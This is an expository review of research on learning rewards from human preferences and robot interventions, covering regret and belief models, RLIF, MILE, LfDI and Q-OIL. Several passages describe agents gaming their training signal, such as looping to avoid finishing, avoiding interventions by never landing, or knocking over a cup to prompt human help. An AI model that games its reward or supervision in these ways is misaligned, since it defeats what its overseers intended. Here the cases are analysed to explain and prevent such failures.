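Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions described the rewards and penalties in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, coins added $1, and roadblocks subtracted $1. Participants first drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

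The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and all answers from people who did poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because these people understood the goal, their error rates may be lower than those of an unfiltered group.

The first analysis held the difference in summed reward between two clips fixed and checked whether the change in value from start to end still affected people's choices. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 at both of the reward differences with enough data. If people judged only by summed reward, it would be zero. But the analysis combines the start and end values into one number, so it doesn't show that people considered both. They might just have preferred clips that ended near the destination.

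The second analysis measured how well each account predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using a loss that is lower for better predictions.

| Account | Loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability (a geometric mean). Regret does better, but neither account predicts individual answers very well. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because neither formula can predict a tie, and a "same" answer therefore has a loss of at least 0.69 under both. The rest could come from slips, differences between people, or a criterion that neither account describes. The game was also a hard test for the regret account, which assumes that people can recognise the best moves. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy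 to spot but the best route was hard to work out.

The accounts differ more in how many answers an algorithm needs. The researchers split the preferences into groups, learned a reward from each group and tested the resulting driver. With about 180 or more preferences per group, both accounts always produced nearly perfect driving. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret account did so more often. The choice of pairs also mattered. The researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward account, and without that batch it produced drivers that did worse than one that moved at random.

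Everyone in this study received the same information, so it shows which formula fits the answers better but not what caused them. The regret formula assumes that the labeller imagines a perfect driver taking over when the clip ends, but someone who expects an average driver might give many of the same answers.

### What the labeller expects of the agent

The belief-based account drops the assumption of a perfect driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate it with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but it may be disastrous if the car sometimes swerves.

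Suppose, using invented numbers, that each minute subtracts 1 from the reward, arriving adds 10 and going over the cliff subtracts 50. One clip of each route shows the first two minutes, and nothing goes wrong in either. The cliff road then needs two more minutes and the inland road six. Both clips begin at the same point, so the value of that point cancels out and the comparison depends only on the reward so far and the expected future reward.

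| What the labeller goes by | Cliff road | Inland road | Chance of preferring the cliff road (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward of the clip | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| The same, plus a perfect drive to the end | 6 | 2 | 98% |
| The same, plus a drive with a 10% risk of falling | 0.2 | 2 | 14% |

The labeller's preference reverses when the expected risk of falling passes about 7%. Two people who have the same goal, watch the same clips and make no errors in answering can therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about the car's ability. An algorithm that uses the summed-reward or regret formula has to model their disagreement as noise or as a difference in goals.

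Dandekar and colleagues tested this influence by priming people with different beliefs about what the agent could do. The priming had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. This is a stronger kind of evidence than the delivery game provides, because the researchers changed the belief themselves rather than inferring it from the answers. Neither of the other two formulas has a term that a change in belief could affect. But priming can also reveal which answer the experimenter hopes for, and a shift in the expected direction doesn't establish that people calculate anything like a sum of advantages.

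The result fits the evidence that people's ratings of a virtual dog depended on its earlier behaviour. If labellers expect the agent to keep behaving as it does now, the belief-based account uses the same advantage as COACH, and their answers should change as the agent improves. Dandekar and colleagues mention that the belief could also come from other sources, for example experience with similar agents or a guess at the best performance an agent of this kind could reach. In those two cases, people's answers could stay the same throughout training.

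Dandekar and colleagues find that a labeller should assume the agent is perfect if comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy. When comparisons are limited or the agent can't learn the best policy, they define the ideal belief about the agent as the one under which the labeller's answers lead to the best agent that training can produce. They prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can reduce performance, which depends on how far the belief is from the ideal. In their simulations, agents usually did best when the labeller's belief was closest to the ideal, and assuming perfection often did harm.

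In the example, if the car still has a 10% risk of falling after training, a labeller who assumes it drives perfectly leads it to take a road worth 0.2 instead of one worth 2. If the car has learned to drive perfectly, a labeller who distrusts it leads it to take the longer road, which is worth 4 less per trip. A designer can reduce both errors by telling labellers what the agent can do, although nobody knows exactly how good it will be until training ends.

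### When an algorithm mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most algorithms fit the summed-reward formula whatever people are judging. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people's answers actually follow regret, the values these algorithms learn as rewards are estimates of the advantage A\*. The regret and summed-reward formulas have the same shape, so the algorithm fits the answers without any sign of the error.

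Treating estimated advantages as rewards does no harm if the estimates are exact. In the button task with a reward of −1 per move, a move towards the button has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards gets the highest possible total, zero, by going straight to the button. It may even learn faster than it would from the true reward, because each advantage already reflects the later consequences of the move. In simulations on 100 small grid worlds, agents did learn faster from estimated advantages.

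The problem arises because choices between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward scale. The algorithm may add an arbitrary constant c to the reward for every move, so that it learns c for a move towards the button and c − 2 for a move away. A step away and a step back then earn a total of 2c − 2. If c is 1.5, the agent gains 1 on every round trip and will never press the button. The same kind of loop let a virtual dog keep earning praise, but here it can arise even if every human answer was correct.

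A constant that is too low has the opposite effect, because every extra move then reduces the agent's total reward and the agent tries to end the task. This is right for pressing a button but wrong for a patrol robot that is supposed to keep going.

Knox and colleagues predicted that the loop with the highest total reward would determine which error occurs. If that total is positive, the agent should avoid finishing, and if it is negative, the agent should try to finish. The researchers compared two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 training runs. One treated them as rewards to accumulate. The other chose the move with the highest number in each state, and the constant doesn't affect that choice because it is the same for every move. The results differed in only 75 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal.

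All of these preferences came from a program that followed the regret formula, so the experiment measures how much harm the algorithm's mistake does under ideal labelling. The mistake usually did no harm, which may explain why the summed-reward formula has worked so well in practice despite fitting people's answers less closely. Knox and colleagues extend the argument to chatbots trained on human preferences. The training methods they discuss are designed to find the single highest-scoring reply to each message, which is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage.

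For agents that do accumulate the learned numbers, the researchers found a partial remedy, which is to include some clips that continue after the task has ended, with every further step fixed at zero. Comparing these with clips in which the agent is still moving gives the numbers a fixed reference point, so the constant is no longer arbitrary. In the simulations, this brought the value of the best move in each state closer to zero, the correct value, but not all the way there. The agents could still have an unintended bias towards finishing a task or putting it off.

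## When people step in to correct a robot

A person supervising a working robot can stay silent most of the time and take over only when something looks wrong, whereas someone comparing two clips has to answer each query. Many learning algorithms treat an intervention as a sign that the robot was behaving badly, and silence as a sign that its behaviour was acceptable.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) used this idea in a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). In a real and a simulated driving task, each supervised by a human expert, EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe how other methods differ in how much they rely on periods without intervention. HG-DAgger copies the person's actions during a takeover and learns nothing from the rest of the session. IWR and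 Sirius also copy the robot's own actions from the periods when nobody intervened. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when someone intervenes and zero otherwise, so the robot does best by never prompting a takeover.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write the supervisor's rule in a form that RLIF's designers also used. The person intervenes in state s if

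Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, a) > B.

The left side is the regret of the robot's action a, and B is the person's tolerance. In the button task, moving the wrong way had a regret of 1.9, so a supervisor would step in if B = 1 but not if B = 2.

To follow this rule, a real person has to notice what the robot is doing, predict correctly where it will lead, act before the robot moves on to something else, and keep the same tolerance over time and across robots.

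Even a supervisor who met all four conditions might not give the robot enough information. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a supervisor who intervened only when a spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every intervention but never landed. Their own method also keeps the robot close to its starting policy, which was enough to make the spacecraft land. All the supervisors in their experiments were programs.

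### Noticing an error and acting on it

People seem to notice most errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded people's reactions to a robot outside the laboratory and found that 97.67% of the robot's errors drew a reaction. The most common reactions were smiling, talking, leaning in for a better look and physically helping the robot. Only physical help would count as an intervention, so an algorithm that learns from takeovers could miss the other reactions.

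The average reaction took 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56. Times can't be negative, so a spread this wide means most people reacted faster than the average and a few took very long. What the robot displays may also matter. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it making a mistake. They took 9.5 seconds on average when the robot's artificial eyes showed more information, and 10.3 seconds when the eyes showed less.

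### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

Shuangge Wang and colleagues tested the conditions about prediction and tolerance in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. They could grab the arm at any time and guide it.

The competent robot was set to succeed in 75% of its attempts, and the incompetent robot in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's motion revealed its target. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so an observer could guess the target early, and illegible motion headed for other holes first. This made six conditions, with ten people in each.

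Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the researchers had planned every motion in advance, and everyone received the full bonus. Planning the motions kept the robot's competence constant, but it also meant that for up to an hour, participants saw no improvement in a robot they thought was learning.

The researchers report that people missed more of the incompetent robot's failures and interfered needlessly more often with the competent one. They had expected the opposite in both cases, and thought people would miss more of the competent robot's failures because they trusted it.

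| Published rate, as the paper defines it | Incompetent robot | Competent robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% | 0.017 |
| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% | 0.022 |

The clarity of the robot's motion had no significant effect on any of these. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

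### Why the base rates matter

The first two rows of that table are conditional on whether the attempt needed a correction, so they are the right rows for comparing robots that fail at different rates. The third row also depends on how often the robot fails, because it is conditional on what the person did.

Suppose the same supervisor watches both robots, misses 5% of failures and needlessly corrects 5% of successes.

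| In 64 attempts | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left uncorrected | 2.4 of 48 (5%) | 0.8 of 16 (5%) |
| Successes corrected | 0.8 of 16 (5%) | 2.4 of 48 (5%) |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Share of corrections that were needless | 1.7% | 13.6% |

The supervisor treats both robots the same way, yet the last two rows differ by a factor of eight. They also closely resemble the published figures of 11.3% against 2.8% and 2.0% against 9.8%, which are supposed to be the other kind of rate.

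The published rates appear to be mislabeled, because they don't match the paper's own counts. An appendix lists 1,411 corrections of the incompetent robot and 539 of the competent one, out of 1,920 attempts each. If the labels were right, there would have been about 1,287 and 608. As labeled, the rates are also inconsistent with each other. If people had missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's 1,440 failures, they would have left 162 failures and about 470 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up 26% of the uncorrected attempts, but the published figure is 4.1%.

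Swapping the first and third rows removes most of the conflict. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures (59 of 1,440) and 7.1% of the competent robot's (34 of 480). To reach the listed totals, they must also have corrected about 30 of the incompetent robot's 480 successes and 93 of the competent robot's 1,440, or roughly 6% of each. The published 2.0% and 9.8% would be the share of corrections that were needless, which works out to 2.1% and 17% from the counts. A few people who interfered constantly could explain the gap between 9.8% and 17%, because they would raise the pooled share more than the average of individual shares.

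On this reading, the main result no longer holds. People would have missed more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers originally predicted, and interfered needlessly with both robots about equally often. The difference in missed failures would also be short-lived, since the published rates of 4.1% and 7.1% no longer differ significantly without the first eight attempts (p = 0.51). The recalculation is an inference from published totals, and only the record of individual attempts could confirm it.

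The labels also affect how far silence can be treated as approval. Shuangge Wang and colleagues advise designers to trust silence less when the robot is competent, because 7.1% of its uncorrected attempts were failures, against 4.1% for the other robot. With the labels exchanged, the figures are 2.8% for the competent robot and 11.3% for the other, so designers should instead trust silence less when the robot is less competent. The 5% supervisor would also lead us to expect this, because a robot that fails most of the time gives its supervisor many more failures to miss, which makes silence weaker evidence of success. This might matter most early in training, when robots fail most.

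### The tolerance moves

The results on timing don't depend on these labels. When the motion was legible, people stopped the competent robot with 16.1% of its path left, on average, and the incompetent one with 4.4% left. For predictable motion, the figures were 14.2% and 4.6%. The stopping times differed little, at 13.6 and 14.8 seconds for legible motion and 13.5 and 14.3 seconds for predictable motion. The researchers had expected the opposite, that trust would make people wait longer with the competent robot.

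So a late correction probably doesn't mean that the person trusted the robot, and a fixed B fits these data poorly. High expectations could explain the difference, but so could effort. Supervisors of the incompetent robot made 47 corrections on average, compared with 18 for the competent one, and may have learned to let the arm travel most of the way before pushing it the last few centimetres. The averages also combine needed and needless corrections, and needless ones were more common with the competent robot. If people make needless corrections early, that would explain part of the difference.

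The statistical tests treat all 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from 60 people, each with their own habits. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate the significance of the timing results.

### What the moment of correction reveals

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether a robot could learn from when a person grabs it. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised the same arm on the same task. They attribute these data to the 2025 study, which reports only 60 participants, so the two papers probably share data, which would mean the second isn't an independent replication.

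People often waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. The earliest corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict, for each moment of a planned path, the probability that the person would already have stepped in. One version received a single feature, based on the noisily rational model, that measured how much the path so far had lengthened the route to the correct hole. The other received this feature and six more, including how directly the arm was heading for the hole, how abruptly it changed direction, how close it stayed to a natural-looking path and how legible its motion was. The seven-feature version better predicted whether and when people would intervene, especially when the data included late corrections.

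No single feature was responsible. Removing the optimality feature made the predictions worse for later corrections, so inefficiency was one of the things people responded to. Removing the distance to the hole improved the predictions. Anjiabei Wang and colleagues suggest that people focus more on how the arm is moving than on how far it has left to go.

The single-feature version is a narrow test of the noisily rational model because it includes only path length. A supervisor could be noisily rational about a reward that also depends on smoothness or collision risk. The researchers also split the data by path, so the same person's corrections could appear in both the training and test sets. The results don't show how well the network would predict corrections from people who weren't in the training data.

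They then used timing to guess which hole the person had in mind. By Bayes' theorem, a possible target becomes more likely if people who wanted that target would tend to step in at this point on this path. The method combines this with the position where the person grabs the gripper and the direction of the first push:

P(goal) ∝ P(time | goal, path)^0.8 × P(grab and push | goal)^0.2.

The exponents set how much each clue counts. Suppose the arm has just passed the red hole on its way to the blue one when someone grabs it. If the timing favours red by 4 to 1 and the first push favours blue by 2 to 1, the combined odds after weighting are about 2.6 to 1 for red.

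When the researchers left out the latest corrections, combining timing with the grab and push located the target better than either clue did alone. When they included those corrections, the combination did worse than the grab and push alone. They had chosen the timing weight of 0.8 using data without the latest corrections. A lower weight might have kept the combination from doing worse, since a weight of zero leaves only the grab and push.

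People usually let go of the gripper very close to the correct hole, so the release point already showed where the shape belonged, and adding timing did not improve on it. Timing is useful in this task because it lets the robot guess the target before the correction is over. It might add more in tasks where the end of a correction doesn't reveal the goal.

### Novices step in earlier

Tolerance also varies with the supervisor. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. Everyone saw the same recording of each tunnel and could intervene once by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, after which the simulation stopped.

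The researchers built a failure into each recording, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage, and timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. The published sums of squares imply a gap of roughly 70 seconds, but interventions within a group typically varied by more than 100 seconds.

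More experienced people said they had given the robot time to recover. One participant with some background waited 10 to 20 seconds after it hit a wall, because it sometimes recovered in that time. Novices more often reacted to an obvious sign, such as the robot standing still. *Q-OIL* (2026) likewise reports that eight people who already knew how to operate robots tended to step in when progress stalled.

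People who stepped in were not always right that the robot needed help. When Jiang and colleagues continued the simulations from the waypoints, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after a novice's intervention than when left alone. In one tunnel, it did better without people's help. An algorithm that treated each of these interventions as proof of bad behaviour would have learned to avoid some actions that were about to work.

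The evidence for the difference between groups is weaker than the p-value of 0.006 suggests. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent observations, even though each person supplied four. The experienced group had only five people. The researchers also grouped people after the study, using the participants' own descriptions of their experience.

Allowing only one intervention may also have affected when people stepped in. People with one chance to help have a reason to save it, and experienced people might be more aware of this. In ordinary supervision, people can intervene again if the first attempt fails.

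### Modelling the decision to intervene

If tolerance depends on the robot and the person, an algorithm could model the decision to step in instead of assuming a fixed rule. Korkmaz and Bıyık do this with a method called MILE. They reason that a supervisor usually can't see the robot's next action until the robot takes it, so the person has to act on a mental model of what the robot will do.

In MILE, the person first thinks of an action a, chosen by the noisily rational rule with β = 1. The probability of an intervention is then

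P(intervene | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, such as 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 16% at −1. Suppose the value of the person's action is 2 higher than the average they expect from the robot. If they have a joystick in hand and c = 1, they step in 84% of the time. If they have to get up and cross the room, so that c = 3, they step in 16% of the time.

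In this model, silence is a weaker sign of approval than most methods assume. It means the person didn't expect the robot to do anything bad enough to be worth the effort of correcting. If the robot then does something unexpected, the earlier silence is little evidence of whether the person approves of that action.

MILE has to learn without being given the action values. Under the noisily rational rule, the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so MILE can use the policy it is learning in place of the values. It trains two neural networks together, one for the person's policy and one for the mental model. Half of the training objective rewards predicting when the person intervened, and the other half rewards matching what the person did. After training, the robot uses only the learned policy.

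In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods after a few sessions. The supervisors in those tests were programs that used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which favoured MILE. Two further tests used real people. In the first, a person supervised an arm fitting an eight-sided block through a tight hole. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts, while the other methods tested improved little.

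The second test involved ten people on the same task. They intervened around 30 to 40% of the time, so a rule that always predicted no intervention would be right around 60 to 70% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than this rule and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Beating the rule shows that people's interventions followed the model to some extent, but not that they weighed values and effort in the way the formula describes.

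The researchers had to set c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, because the scale of the log-probabilities varied between tasks. They also assumed that the mental model was accurate, and showed each participant three attempts by the robot beforehand to make this more likely. Because their model uses only the current situation, it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, as the experienced supervisors in the tunnels did.

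### Learning from interventions that come too late

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) deals with supervisors who wait before stepping in. If a car drifts off the road and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. A method that treats only the last few moments before the takeover as mistakes will also count much of the drift as acceptable, because the supervisor had not yet stepped in.

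Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that errors accumulate over a window of recent steps and that the person takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α. After each intervention, the expert reports how late it was:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious one, such as a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
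4. It had already crashed, or the expert could no longer prevent it.

LfDI uses these labels to choose which uncorrected stretches of driving to compare with a stretch that triggered an intervention. If the expert intervened at tolerance level 2, that stretch must have accumulated more error than one that passed without an intervention at level 1 or 2. But it may not be worse than an uncorrected stretch at level 3, because a distracted expert could have let a worse mistake go, so LfDI doesn't make that comparison.

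The algorithm learns a cost for every action from these comparisons, using the same exponential formula that other methods use for choices between clips. To keep the costs realistic, it also adds random changes to the expert's actions and learns to predict a cost that matches the size of each change. Finally, it trains the robot to choose low-cost actions everywhere and to copy the expert where the expert's actions are available.

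Human experts supervised cars in three driving simulators, though the paper doesn't report how many. The table shows how often the trained cars crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (copies takeovers) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL (also learns from silence) | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, LfDI's cars also travelled nearly twice as far as HG-DAgger's, at a slightly lower speed. EIL's cars drove fastest and always crashed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how EIL handles periods without corrections, which led it to overrate driving that the experts had been slow to correct. At the intersection, the three methods differed little, and each completed the turn about half the time.

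LfDI used more information than the other methods, including extra recordings of unsupervised crashes. Without those recordings, its highway failure rate rose to 50%, still well below the other methods' rates. The experts' reports of their own delay also mattered. When the algorithm instead used the target researchers had given the experts for how much error to tolerate, the failure rate was 58%.

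Because the experts had a target, the study doesn't measure how late people would normally be. But Zhu and colleagues say that delays also arose without prompting, when an expert reacted too slowly or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

To measure how delay affects learning, they used a simulated walking humanoid, with a program as the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for people to control. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of interventions with short, medium and long delays, and its average reward was 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively. With 150 long-delay interventions, LfDI reached 3,863, recovering more than half of the loss. The program could report its tolerance exactly, whereas a person has to judge in hindsight how late they were, and the driving experiments did not check how accurately the experts could do this.

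## How good people's corrections are

A supervisor who takes over at the right moment can still control the robot badly. HG-DAgger copies whatever the person does during a takeover, as if every correction were expert behaviour. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, instead assumes that some takeovers will be good and others bad, because humanoids are so hard to control remotely.

### Corrections measured against a trained policy

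The *Q-OIL* study measured the quality of corrections directly. Eight people, all with experience of controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks by trial and error. The tasks involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. People watched the arm from two camera views and could take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moved the gripper in three directions. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control.

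To judge these actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its action values. The robot earned a reward only when it succeeded, so a lower value meant it was more steps from success.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrections in which the person's action had a higher value than the robot's | 51.8% to 69.9%, depending on the person |
| Steps to the goal after an action, relative to the best action | 3.16 for takeovers, 1.91 for demonstrations |
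| Takeovers that made slower progress than the reference policy would have | 83.0% |
| Takeovers that left the robot further from the goal | 30.1% |

One participant's actions were better than the robot's only slightly more than half the time. Even for the best participant, the robot's own action was at least as good in 30% of corrections. A robot that copied every correction would often have replaced a better action with a worse one.

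The step ratio is the number of steps left to the goal after the person's action, divided by the number left after the best action. If the person's action leaves the robot 30 steps away and the best action leaves it 20 steps away, the ratio is 1.5. Takeovers had a worse ratio than demonstrations for every participant.

The researchers also scored whole takeovers. Suppose a takeover lasts 20 steps and begins when the robot is 50 steps from the goal. If it ends 40 steps from the goal, the robot has progressed at half the pace of the reference policy. If it ends 55 steps away, the takeover has left the robot 5 steps farther from the goal.

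All these figures depend on the reference policy, which was itself trained. If it always grasps an object from the left, it may have little experience of grasping from the right and undervalue that action when a person takes it. The ratio of 3.16 is also surprisingly high for single actions. One wrong move usually adds about two steps, one away and one back. If the goal was 30 steps away, it would then take 32, a ratio of only 1.07. For the average to reach 3.16, either people made many of their mistakes very close to the goal, or they made moves that were hard to undo, such as dropping the object, or the reference policy's values were too low for moves it rarely made itself.

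The comparison with demonstrations is more reliable, because both were scored against the same reference policy. But part of the gap may reflect harder situations, since a takeover starts wherever the robot has got into trouble, while a demonstration starts from an ordinary position.

The people and the fully trained robots both succeeded at the tasks about 70 to 80% of the time. But in the states where people had taken over, the trained robots would choose different actions, with values at least as high as those of the people's actions. The researchers think people and robots had often settled on different strategies for the same task. If so, even a sensible correction can be a poor one to copy, because a robot that mixes two strategies may not manage to carry out either one.

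### What was happening before a takeover

The eight people didn't closely follow the common rule for simulated supervisors, which is to step in when the robot's current action has too much regret, meaning it is too much worse than the best action. Regret was nearly the same whether or not they took over. The robot's progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases better.

The researchers built a simulated teacher on this finding. It checks whether

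V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago) < δ,

where V\* is the value of the robot's situation under the reference policy. If so, the teacher steps in with a high probability, and otherwise with a lower one. The values that best fitted the human data were k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the robot has to lose ground, and by quite a lot. If success is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99, a robot 35 steps from success would have to fall back to about 61 steps away. People may well respond to slow progress too, but the fitted rule mostly detects setbacks.

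The table shows how well three rules predicted people's takeovers.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. The result may also partly reflect participants following instructions. According to the paper, they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress", and the researchers may have told them to do this.

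### Treating corrections as hints

If people's corrections are useful on average but often wrong, a robot could treat them as suggestions to try. The Q-OIL algorithm does this by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. The robot then tries similar actions more often and eventually learns from the task reward whether they work.

A simple version of this idea would teach the robot to make mistakes so that a person takes over. Suppose an arm can reach for a cup carefully and finish the task in three steps, or rush and knock the cup over. If it rushes, a person takes over on the next step and needs five steps to finish. Success is worth 1, each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, and each step under human control earns a bonus of 0.1.

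| First move | Value from the task reward alone | Value if later bonuses count too |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reach | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rushed reach | 0.59 | 0.96 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner would add up all the rewards that follow a move, including the five bonuses. It would learn to knock the cup over because doing so prompts the person to help.

Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of action values. The first, Q_task, uses only the task reward. The second is

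Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

Here r is the task reward and b is the bonus, which is zero unless the person is in control. The last term is the discounted value of the next state s′ and the robot's next action a′. Because that value comes from Q_task, a bonus raises only the value of the step that earned it. In the example, the rushed reach stays at 0.59, while the person's first move after taking over rises from 0.66 to 0.76. The robot chooses its actions using Q_opt, with a small pull towards copying the person's actions.

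In a demonstration on a 20-by-20 grid with a single set of values, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. In the robot simulations, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the version with one set of values got worse as the bonus grew.

The researchers argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because people intervene less as the robot improves, so the algorithm trains on bonus steps less and less often. That seems only partly right, because if an action appears in the records only as a human correction, its recorded reward always includes the bonus, however rarely the algorithm revisits it. The robot has to try the action without help to learn its ordinary value. A small bonus limits the damage, since it can make an action look better by at most b.

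### Results with people and real robots

Four people tested six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. Q-OIL did best and required fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned something, but the researchers think it relied too much on copying imperfect corrections. RLIF and HIL failed to learn within the allotted training time. RLIF penalises the robot for causing a takeover, while HIL feeds corrections into ordinary reinforcement learning without a bonus.

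One person supervised training on a real robot arm for three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used the method to improve a pretrained model that controlled two arms. They compared the method with BC+RL, the same method without the bonus.

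| Task | Success with BC+RL | Success with Q-OIL | Share of training under human control (BC+RL, Q-OIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 attempts | 25.2%, 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts | 23.8%, 10.7% |

With only ten attempts each, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for coffee beans about 18% of the time. The backpack gap is much too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts. But the paper appears to describe one training run per method, and another run might have turned out differently.

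The closest evidence on whether a robot can safely copy corrections comes from a further simulation, in which the researchers varied the skill of a programmed supervisor. When the supervisor always succeeded at the task, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL, so copying worked well. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the supervisor succeeded only about half the time. Copying therefore seems reasonable when the person controlling the robot is nearly perfect, which the eight participants were not, despite their experience.

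### Can a simulated teacher stand in for people?

Most researchers test their algorithms on simulated teachers, so a simulated teacher that made the same algorithms succeed and fail as real people do would be very useful. The Q-OIL researchers ranked their six methods by final success rate with the four human supervisors, then repeated the ranking with three simulated teachers. These three gave corrections of similar quality and differed only in when they stepped in. One stepped in based on recent progress, one in response to poor actions and one at random.

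Only the progress-based simulated teacher ranked the six methods in the same order as people did. HG-DAgger looked better with the teacher that reacted to poor actions, and HIL looked better with the random one. A researcher who uses the wrong simulated teacher could therefore choose the wrong algorithm.

The test was less demanding than it appears from the 1 in 720 chance that a random ordering of six methods would match the human one. Two of the methods had failed to learn with people, so their order may mean little. Three others were closely related versions of Q-OIL (the full method, one without copying and one without the bonus). The human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, and the researchers had used both tasks, among others, to fit the simulated teacher. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences between methods were. The result is a good reason to try this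 teacher on new algorithms and tasks, but it doesn't yet show that the teacher can replace people.

### Naming better actions without taking control

Another way to collect corrections is to let the robot carry on while a person records what it should have done. This is the labelling scheme in DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from which HG-DAgger takes its name:

1. Train the robot to copy some demonstrations.
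2. Let it run, mistakes included.
3. Ask the person for the right action in every state the robot visited.
4. Add these labels to the data, retrain the robot and repeat from step 2.

DAgger addresses a weakness of copying demonstrations. An expert driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so a car that only copies the expert has few examples of how to get back. In the worst case, its errors grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger collects examples in the places where the robot goes wrong, and under certain conditions errors then grow only in proportion to the length.

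That guarantee depends on good labels, which are hard for people to give. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that the person never sees the effect of the action they name. A driver who steers too far left notices and steers back, but someone labelling a recording can keep asking for too much left because the car never responds. The robot's mistakes also lead it into positions that call for more complicated actions than the person would need when doing the task well.

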